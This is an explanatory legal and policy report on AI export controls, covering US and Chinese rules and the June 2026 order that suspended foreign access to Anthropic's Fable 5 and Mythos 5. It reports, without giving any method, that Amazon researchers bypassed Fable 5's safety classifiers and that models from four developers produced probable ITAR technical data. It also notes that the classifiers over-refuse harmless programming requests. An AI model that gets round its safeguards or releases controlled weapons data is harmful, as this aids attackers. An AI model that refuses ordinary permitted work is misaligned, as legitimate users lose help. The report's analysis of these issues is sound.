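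The Senate bill is also more specific about harm. Its examples include training a model that makes it substantially easier to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or one that automatically finds and exploits software flaws across many targets. The bill is therefore mainly about foreigners who use American chips to build dangerous models, and much less about those who ask an American model for help.

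*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), agrees that the House text appears to give BIS authority over access to models. IAPS doesn't think Congress has to avoid this, but it wants clear limits on what BIS could do. For the Senate bill, it recommends adding platforms, including services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. That would cover hosted fine-tuning, and "operate" might also cover ordinary API access. The bill would still be limited to items on the Commerce Control List, so BIS's authority would come from the chips running the model, not from the model itself.

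The Senate bill went to the Banking Committee and was still there when IAPS wrote, after the June letter. Both bills list remote access separately from export, which gives some support to the view that existing law does not cover queries. That support is limited, because legislators often write bills to clarify a power that an agency may already have, and a bill that one chamber passed in 2026 is weak evidence of what a 2018 statute means.

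### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

BIS dealt with rented chips in November 2026 without waiting for a new statute. IAPS had estimated that renting could raise China's supply of advanced computing power by about 60 percent, based on reports that Chinese firms might rent the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Under the 2009 opinion, the renting itself was not an export. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) mostly keeps that reasoning but adds a condition on exporting the chips. Exporters of advanced chips need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

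Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. An H100 rates a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The rule adds linked sites together, so operators can't stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work among them. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Centres that were already serving them have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

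BIS describes the rule as one for overseas data centres, so it seems to change nothing for a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The law firm Wiley Rein concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud services but not entirely overturned it.

Neither BIS's summary nor Morrison Foerster lists a new licence requirement for querying a model. But the rule covers "direct or indirect access" to large amounts of computing power, and a Chinese company that sent millions of prompts a day to a model in a Malaysian data centre would use a great deal of it without renting any chips. It is unclear whether that counts as indirect access, but an individual customer would never come near the threshold.

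The rule uses "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier documents used "artificial intelligence". BIS explains that Executive Order 14434 replaced one term with the other. An "SI model" is therefore an ordinary AI model and need not be smarter than people.

The November rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. The rescission also removes entry 4E091, the control on model weights. Sending the weights of a leading model abroad is still an export, but a company seems to need no licence unless another entry, an embargo, an end-use rule or a letter applies. Yet one company understood the June letter to require a licence before foreigners could use its models.

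### China's draft rules

China has given a direct official answer on API access. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), issued jointly with the science ministry on 16 October, proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The ministries took comments until 15 November. Until the revised list takes effect, companies must register before they export any of the technologies, for instance by selling the rights abroad or licensing a foreign company to use them.

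On the same day, the commerce ministry's spokesperson answered a question about whether the list would cover companies that install models overseas or let foreign users call them (Xinhua, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). The spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Installing a restricted model abroad would therefore be a technology export, but serving it through an API, an app, a web page or hosted software would not. Putting a lightweight version on a user's own device would not count either, which is surprising because that user gets a copy of something.

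The draft would prohibit the export of 14 technologies, including AI that writes and mutates malicious code by itself. Xinhua quotes the ministry's spokesperson as concerned that non-state groups could get hold of such AI. The assurance about APIs covers only models in the restricted category, so it doesn't settle whether a company could sell foreigners access to a system built on prohibited technology.

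China also differs from the United States on open-weight models. The Chinese list would exclude technology that is already public, much as the EAR excludes published software. But a company publishing a listed technology for the first time would need a licence, which the government would grant automatically. The ministry would therefore learn of the release, whereas the US rules don't generally require a developer to tell anyone.

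### Five transactions compared

The table applies these approaches to five things a company might do. "Export" means the transaction falls under export controls, though it may not need a licence. The first column of answers follows BIS's published opinions and the November rule, and the second shows what would change if BIS treated access to a model as a release.

| Transaction | BIS's published position | If access is release | House bill | Senate bill | China's draft, for a restricted model |
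| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sending weights to a company abroad | Export | Export | No change | No change | Export |
| Showing weights to a foreign employee at home | Deemed export, unless weights are object code | Same | Also remote access if the weights are on a server elsewhere | No change | Unclear, since nothing leaves China |
| Answering an API call from abroad | No export of the model | Export | BIS could control it | Probably not covered | Not an export |
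| Renting out chips in a data centre abroad | No export, but the chips may need a licence | Same | BIS could control it | BIS could control it for the four named countries | Not addressed by the spokesperson |
| Installing a model on the company's own server abroad | Export | Export | BIS could also control foreigners' use of it | Probably no change | Export, with an automatic licence if the risk is manageable |

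All the approaches treat sending weights abroad as an export. They disagree most about API calls, but BIS's opinions lead to the same result as the Chinese draft, so the disagreement isn't simply between a strict country and a lenient one.

The last row shows that a company can export a model without giving its users any new capability. Suppose a US company serves its German customers from a data centre in Virginia, then installs a copy of the model in Frankfurt to give them faster answers. On BIS's published position, the company has now exported the model. The weights are now in Germany, where somebody might steal them or a court might seize them, but the customers can do nothing they couldn't do before, and the company can still cut them off. The Chinese draft takes some account of this by offering an automatic licence when a company installs a model on its own foreign cloud. A company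 that handed the weights to a German customer would give up control of them and would have to apply for a licence in the ordinary way.

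## The US order that cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. It withdrew the order on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. This seems to be the only time a government has treated use of a model already on the market as an export.

### From release to shutdown

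According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organizations that defend computer systems.

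A week before the release, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most advanced models before releasing them. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly created no mandatory licence or permit. Officials had 60 days to develop classified tests for deciding which models it covered, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. Those 60 days had barely begun when Fable 5 came out. But several people told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that this launch would be the first test case (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the launch, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

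The government acted after Amazon warned officials on 11 June that its researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives both sides' versions of the next day. An official said the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

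The order was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. BIS can send one privately and with immediate effect. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment, usually to restrict sales to particular customers who may be involved in weapons work. Broader public rules have often followed. The letter to Anthropic covered everyone except US citizens and permanent residents.

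### Why Anthropic shut out everyone

In principle, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans, but it said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. A provider can estimate a user's location, but not their nationality. Under the order, a Canadian programmer in Seattle with a green card could have used Fable 5, but a Canadian colleague on a work visa could not. To tell them apart, Anthropic would have needed documents from both, and from every other employee who used the model through a company account. It had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people and could not have collected those documents in an evening. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship and nationality data, which might make a narrower shutdown possible next time.

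The shutdown also hit users whom the US government presumably wanted to have the models. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reports that the National Security Agency, which had been using the latest version of Mythos, was among those affected. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too. Rozenshtein pointed out three days later that barring them might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

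Axios notes that Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries on its own. That block can't have been perfect, since people can hide their location. But on paper, the order mainly extended the block to people in friendly countries and foreigners living in the United States.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two sources of authority. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the department had never used this power before. The other is a rule that lets BIS require a licence if it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

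The second ground poorly fits a ban on all foreigners, because the rule concerns particular countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But it finds no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

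The best defence of the order's breadth is probably that a provider can't tell a Chinese intelligence officer from a Canadian lawyer, so the officer could evade a ban on Chinese users alone. But the officer could also evade the actual order by posing as an American, since it left Americans free to use the models. That gap closed only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American and so cut off everyone.

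The power over emerging technologies isn't tied to a list of countries, so it fits a worldwide ban better. Its weakness is that the statute requires an interagency and public notice process before the department identifies an emerging technology. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether the department had gone through that process. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, because is-informed letters follow a different process from licence applications, S&P Global (2026) reports. That may be a fair description of how BIS issues letters, but it doesn't answer the members' question about emerging technologies.

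Both grounds also require something to have been exported. BIS had told cloud companies for years that remote use of software was not an export, and Mayer Brown describes the order as a break with that position. If the controlled item was the model itself, the order was also the first time the department had treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. To count as technology, the model would have to be needed for some other item, and Lutnick did not identify one. The regulatory definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown says the word has been there since at least 1996 and doubts that it refers to AI.

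Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, was more sympathetic and called the legal framework "facially plausible". But he thought the government would have to justify a ban on all foreign access as a precaution, needed because Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. The legal case would then depend on an unresolved technical dispute between the two sides.

Mayer Brown also suggests a more orderly way to impose such a control. Once BIS identifies the technical features that concern it, it could publish a control in a holding category of the Commerce Control List. Other developers could then see what level of ability would bring their models under the control.

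### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Officials gave several reasons for the order, and not all of them support the same remedy. In the letter, Lutnick cited diversion to foreign military intelligence. An administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The official's reason supports delaying the release for everyone, because unpatched systems are as exposed to American hackers as to foreign ones.

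Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials also thought some of the Anthropic partners that already had Mythos were too closely linked to China, reportedly with a South Korean telecommunications company in mind. Of all the reasons for the order, this is the closest to a traditional proliferation concern, but it would have supported removing a single partner.

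The remaining reason was Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of technology advisers, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). A senior official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". On this account, officials used export law mainly because it was the quickest way to make a company withdraw a product.

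A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and that officials had given it no details. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order and found that the report described only a few minor software flaws, all previously known. Before the launch, the US government, the UK institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once.

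Anthropic conceded that somebody would probably find one eventually, because no provider can make perfect safeguards. It objected to the standard, arguing that if one narrow failure were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

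Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models, and several weaker ones found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If those tests are right, a Chinese intelligence service could have got the results in Amazon's report with a Chinese model. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

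These tests show what Amazon's researchers obtained, but not what a more determined attacker might have obtained by building on the same method. Officials told Fox Business that the method unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities, whereas Anthropic says it exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they didn't surpass the bar set by Mythos. By that standard, the central question was whether Fable 5's users could get above that bar, and the government has not published evidence that they could.

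Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and said that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) carried out such evaluations. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the original safeguards and the later ones, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent the letter.

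Some observers suspected the order was punishment, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the denial harder to believe by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

### How the models came back

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5 without a licence, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The letter did not mention Fable 5, so the government had first released Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. That makes some sense if the concern is who the users are, because officials had a list of the institutions and knew nothing about most of Fable's customers. But the policy had changed since the first letter. A French engineer at a listed company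 could now use the stronger model, while an American lawyer still couldn't use the weaker one. DW points out that the administration did not reveal how it would vet organizations or on what grounds it would admit them.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Spencer Fane lists three commitments that Anthropic had made:

- to look for security risks and deal with them
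- to work with the government on standards for current and future releases
- to tell the government about malicious activity

In its own announcement, Anthropic promised government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help with the testing. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to set aside computing power for government research.

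The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The figure applies to one known method, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks undiscovered methods. CAISI's tests are better evidence, but only Anthropic's description of them is public.

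The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to refuse many probably innocent requests as a safety margin, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. Anthropic thinks all the bypasses reported so far stayed within or close to this margin. The government's intervention therefore probably made the model less useful to defenders, in exchange for blocking behaviour that Anthropic considered routine defensive work.

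Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores four things: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's tests, the June case would score very low on how far it took users beyond existing tools. Under such a scale, any officials who disagreed would have had to say which of the four scores they disputed.

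The department withdrew the licence requirement but reserved the right to bring it back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Customers got no protection, and Spencer Fane notes that the detailed terms are secret, that the letter sets no criteria for a new order, and that it gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

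On 23 June, one of those customers sued in federal court in Washington to have the order set aside. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Anthropic was not a party to the suit and kept negotiating.

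Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. According to Harvard Law Review, Legion also relied on the ban on controlling "informational materials" in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind many US sanctions. No court has had to decide whether a model or its answers count as such materials, but the question would matter to any future attempt to restrict access through sanctions.

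Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion dropped the suit after access returned, so the court did not decide the question here either. Spencer Fane represented Legion, which may have influenced the firm's criticism of the letters. Diana Shutzer, one of the lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

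The government's claim that access can be a release therefore remains untested. A similar claim may well go untested again, because a company cut off from its customers has good reason to settle quickly, and its customers lose their reason to sue once service returns.

### Who gets new models first

The order named only Anthropic, but it also affected other companies. On 26 June, the day of the second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).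 The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

No one has reported that OpenAI received a licence requirement, but the company had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market. In July, a member of Congress asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they didn't follow the path in the executive order.

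Later in July, CNBC reported that a new federal programme called Gold Eagle would decide which partners could join the early release of new models. A White House official denied this, saying that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" (Quartz (2026)). Both accounts could be partly true, since a company may formally make a decision without feeling free to choose otherwise.

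In early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed to a voluntary framework for government review, which the administration decided not to publish. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered, what its thresholds were, or which "trusted partners" would get early access. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* whether it would let companies share models with other governments.

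No second order against an AI model seems to have become public since July, and BIS's November rule concerns chips and servers. But is-informed letters are normally confidential. Axios reported the first one the day Lutnick sent it, and customers would have noticed the missing models anyway. A letter that stopped a model before its release might go unnoticed.

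## Two other legal routes: controlled answers and weapons assistance

The June letter treated use of a whole model as an export, but a government worried about weapons has two narrower tools. It can control a particular answer as technical information, or it can forbid a provider from helping a weapons programme, even with information that anyone may have. US law already allows both. Whether an answer is controlled depends mainly on what the model wrote, while the ban on help depends mainly on what the provider knew about the customer.

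### When an answer is controlled information

The EAR cover technical information about dual-use items. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover arms, which the department describes in its Munitions List. The ITAR control "technical data", meaning information required to design, develop, produce, operate, repair or modify an item on that list. The EAR's equivalent term is "technology".

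Neither definition mentions an author. Just Security therefore argues that existing law clearly covers a model's answers, since a missile guidance schematic is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked file. Rozenshtein says only that the EAR definition "arguably" covers them. The wording favours Just Security's reading, but when its article was written, neither agency had issued authoritative guidance.

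The rules don't cover most technical conversation. The ITAR exclude general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles that schools and universities commonly teach, so a model can explain why rocket nozzles are bell-shaped. If it calculates the contour of a nozzle for a particular missile, it has probably produced technical data.

The ITAR are also stricter than the EAR about who may receive information. Lawfare notes that the EAR have various exceptions for allied countries, whereas the ITAR require permission for virtually any export of technical data to a foreign person. Because the Munitions List includes some biological agents, researchers who test whether a model could help someone weaponize anthrax may have a legal problem just for discussing the results with a foreign colleague. This makes it harder to find out what information models can provide.

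Other countries' definitions lead to similar results. 3PB, a British barristers' chambers, says that a model is itself controlled technology only if it meets a listed specification or conveys information necessary for controlled items. 3PB adds that a company might train a model on its own designs for a harmless purpose and still get answers relevant to weapons. Canada's definition of controlled technology includes technical assistance as well as data, according to the law firm Lavery.

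None of this rescues the June order, which, as Harvard Law Review points out, named two models and did not mention individual answers.

### The Law Reform Institute's test

In 2025, the Law Reform Institute tested whether public models would produce information controlled under the ITAR. It worked with an expert who had classified items for the State Department, and asked models from four leading US developers about several categories of arms on the Munitions List. Just Security reports that every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category. The testers asked straightforward questions and didn't try to trick the models.

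That is decent evidence that the legal problem is real, but much weaker evidence of danger. The institute wanted to show that models could produce such information and did not systematically measure how often they do. It didn't build anything to check whether the answers were right. (It is debatable whether a wrong answer counts as technical data, since a wrong dimension isn't required to make a part.) The classification was an expert's opinion, not a State Department ruling. The institute also kept the categories secret to avoid giving anyone a roadmap, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

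The testers used no jailbreaks, so a determined user could probably have got more from the models. Models and some of their safeguards have improved a great deal since 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how today's models would perform.

### The provider as exporter

Someone has to be responsible for an export. Under the EAR, the exporter is roughly the person in the United States with the authority to decide on and control sending an item abroad. If a user in China gets controlled data from a US model, that user is the recipient. According to Just Security, the most defensible candidate for exporter is the company that developed the model, runs it and gave the user access.

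BIS's 2009 advice to cloud companies about their customers' results suggests that an AI company is not the exporter of its model's answers, but those customers were running their own programs. An AI company supplies the program that writes the answer, and if the customer is abroad, there may be no one else in the United States who could be considered the exporter.

An American who gets an answer from a model and emails it to a foreign client is an ordinary exporter. It is less clear who the exporter is when more than one company is involved. If a small software firm builds a product on a large developer's API and sells it abroad, either company might be the exporter. The Just Security argument covers only cases in which one company both develops and deploys the model.

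The question matters because civil liability for export violations is strict, so the government can fine an exporter that neither intended the violation nor knew about it. According to Just Security, the company would not automatically escape liability even if a user had jailbroken the model. A criminal conviction requires a wilful violation. The Export Control Reform Act sets the maximum civil fine for one violation at $300,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction (here perhaps a few cents) if that is higher.

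Companies that ship goods avoid such fines by classifying each item before sending it. According to Just Security, this often takes an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient as well as the information. Sending something to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence. Giving the same thing to a South African in the United States may be a deemed export, and sending it to a Russian in Russia may be forbidden altogether.

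Automation might help with part of this. IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* describes an early test in which language models showed promise at sorting items into export categories, though IAPS calls for further tests with more realistic inputs and a wider variety of items. But even a perfect classifier would only identify what an answer was about, not who was reading it.

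Providers are in a better position with their own employees, whose nationality they know. The risk inside a company may be higher than outside, because staff sometimes use models that are more capable than the public ones and don't yet have the same safeguards. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use. Under such a plan, a company would log what employees ask internal models, screen the people with access, provide training, and conduct regular audits.

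### Published information and newly written answers

Information that is already public generally falls outside both sets of rules. Models learn largely from public text, so this exclusion covers many, though not necessarily all, of their answers. If the engineer with the inaccurate machine tool gets a paragraph that restates a maintenance manual on a public website, the provider has not exported controlled technology under the EAR.

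Just Security gives three reasons why the exclusions may not cover other answers. First, a model can combine scattered facts, or reason beyond them, to produce information that nobody has published. Second, the two sets of rules define public information differently. The ITAR list particular channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and some university research, while the EAR accept anything available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Third, an answer isn't a publication, because only one user receives it, even if anyone can use the model.

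The argument about combination matters most, but it can be taken too far. The exclusions apply to information however it is worded, so a model doesn't create controlled technology by paraphrasing a textbook. A reply that puts ten published facts in a useful order is harder to classify, because the order may be what a weapons engineer was missing. A human consultant would have the same difficulty classifying an answer but might have a week to check the literature, whereas a model has seconds.

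Sanctions law exempts "informational materials", which Legion argues includes models and their answers. Harvard Law Review describes the exemption as one for preexisting materials, so an answer that a model writes on request may fall outside it too.

### Nuclear information

The United States treats nuclear weapons information differently from all other technical information. The Atomic Energy Act defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of enriched uranium and plutonium, or the use of those materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. People call such information "born secret" because it is restricted without an official having to classify it first. The government has taken the position that this applies even to ideas that private citizens work out for themselves.

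On that view, a model that worked out an undisclosed feature of a bomb from published physics would have produced restricted data, even if the information was new and no government scientist had been involved. The Act's criminal penalties for passing on such data are narrower than the definition. They apply only to someone who intends to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or who at least has reason to believe the data will be used that way.

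*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) proposes the Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, but its own account suggests the Act is difficult to enforce. Prosecutors rarely bring cases over restricted data, partly because a public trial may reveal more secrets. In 2008, the government arrested Ben-Ami Kadish for passing documents to Israel, some of which contained restricted data on nuclear weapons, but charged him with espionage rather than a violation of the Act.

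The Act also forbids Americans to take part, even indirectly, in producing enriched uranium or plutonium abroad without the Energy Department's permission. The ban applies whether or not their help involves a secret.

### Laws against helping

Treaties, export rules and criminal law often ban helping others get weapons. The table compares the main bans that might apply to an AI service.

| Rule | Who must not help | Whom or what they must not help | What the helper must know |
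| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article I | The five recognized nuclear-weapon states | Any other state seeking nuclear weapons | Not stated |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article III | Member states | Any state, group of states or international organization | Not stated |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article I | Member states | Anyone | Not stated |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | All states, which must also outlaw private help | Non-state groups | Left to national law |
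| EAR end-use rules | Anyone exporting an item subject to the EAR | Nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons work | That such a use is highly probable, unless BIS has sent a notice |
| EAR US-person rule | US citizens, residents and companies, and anyone in the United States | The same work, and some countries' military intelligence | That the service may assist it, unless BIS has sent a notice |
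| ITAR rule on defence services | US persons | Foreign persons designing, making or using arms | Nothing, for a civil fine |
| EU rule on technical assistance | People and companies in the EU | Weapons of mass destruction, and military uses in embargoed countries | That the listed items involved are meant for such a use |

The assistance clauses in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention cover help to other states but not to terrorist groups. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids helping "anyone". Resolution 1540 fills much of the gap by requiring every state to outlaw private help to non-state groups.

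All of these duties fall on governments, and providers must comply with the national laws that implement them. The US statutes on biological and chemical weapons both punish people who *knowingly* assist. The three treaties also protect the exchange of science and technology for peaceful purposes, so it would be odd to read "assist" as covering general access to a tool that people mostly use for peaceful work.

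The US-person rule fits AI services best. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained during the Biden administration that the rule covers "support" for weapons work, including any contract or service that may assist it, even if everything involved is foreign, open-source or otherwise uncontrolled. The rule therefore applies whether or not a query releases the model. If a US company knows that a customer is designing a missile for a foreign government, it needs a licence to let that customer use its model, even to tidy up a spreadsheet for the project.

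According to CSET, these rules don't cover help from a provider that neither knows how the help will be used nor has received a notice from BIS. They also don't cover what foreigners do abroad with items outside US jurisdiction. Activity entirely inside the United States that involves no foreign person falls under ordinary criminal law.

BIS (2025) applied the same rules to AI training in a policy statement issued that May. BIS warned that a US person may need a licence to support the training of a model for a company headquartered in China or another embargoed country, if the person knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement covers chips and training rather than answers to prompts, but its reasoning also applies to answers, because a company that answers a weapons designer's questions is providing a service, just like one that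 rents out chips.

The EU rule covers advice, training and the passing on of skills, including electronically, a description that fits a chatbot fairly well. A company needs authorization if the authorities have told it that listed items may be intended for a prohibited use. If the company finds this out itself, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether it needs authorization. The rule exempts public information and basic scientific research. The help must also be connected with listed items, so general help to a weapons laboratory may fall outside the rule, although member states can extend it to unlisted items.

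### What an automated service knows

A human consultant who hears a client mention a secret missile project knows about it. If a user tells a model the same thing, the company that runs the model may not know, because its employees may never see the conversation. The company's software has processed the conversation, but no court seems to have decided whether that means the company knows what was said.

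Providers can't rely completely on ignorance. CSET explains that "knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, and that an exporter that deliberately avoids learning the facts counts as knowing them. BIS tells exporters to look for "red flags", such as an order that doesn't fit the customer's business, and to resolve their suspicions before going ahead. The 2025 statement repeats that companies may not "self-blind".

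A provider that ignored its own alerts about an account would have a weak defence. A provider that kept no records because its business customers wanted privacy would have a stronger one, but BIS might reject it if it thought the company had chosen not to look. A provider that answered twenty harmless-looking questions from twenty accounts, all belonging to one weapons laboratory, would probably not have had knowledge in the legal sense. Splitting a project into pieces that look harmless is easy, so the ban on help is weakest against organized users.

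General-purpose services also have some protection under ordinary US liability law. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by knowing that the Islamic State used their services and failing to remove it. An AI provider could cite that case, but its model generates the assistance itself, whereas Twitter only carried other people's posts.

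BIS can remove the doubt by telling a provider that a named customer is a risk. This is the same kind of notice as the June letter, but about a user instead of a model. The notice works only while the customer uses an account that the provider can link to that name.

### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution may limit both approaches, because a model's answer is usually text and advice is usually speech. The closest precedent is a 1979 case about an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish. Morland had used unclassified sources and interviews, but the government argued that the article was still restricted data, and a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication. The judge doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide but thought it might offer a medium-sized country "a ticket to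 by-pass blind alleys".

That also fairly describes what a good technical assistant provides. But *United States v. The Progressive* is a weak precedent, because the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, and no appeals court ruled on it. Mark and Scher call such an order a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Still, blocking one answer to one user suppresses much less speech than stopping a magazine from publishing.

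In the encryption cases, two professors, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption source code. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that such code was expressive as cryptographers used it, but it later withdrew the opinion. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit went further and held that source code in general is protected as speech, comparing it to a musical score. In 2001 the Second Circuit also treated code as speech, in a case about software for unlocking DVDs, but upheld a ban on posting the software because of what it did.

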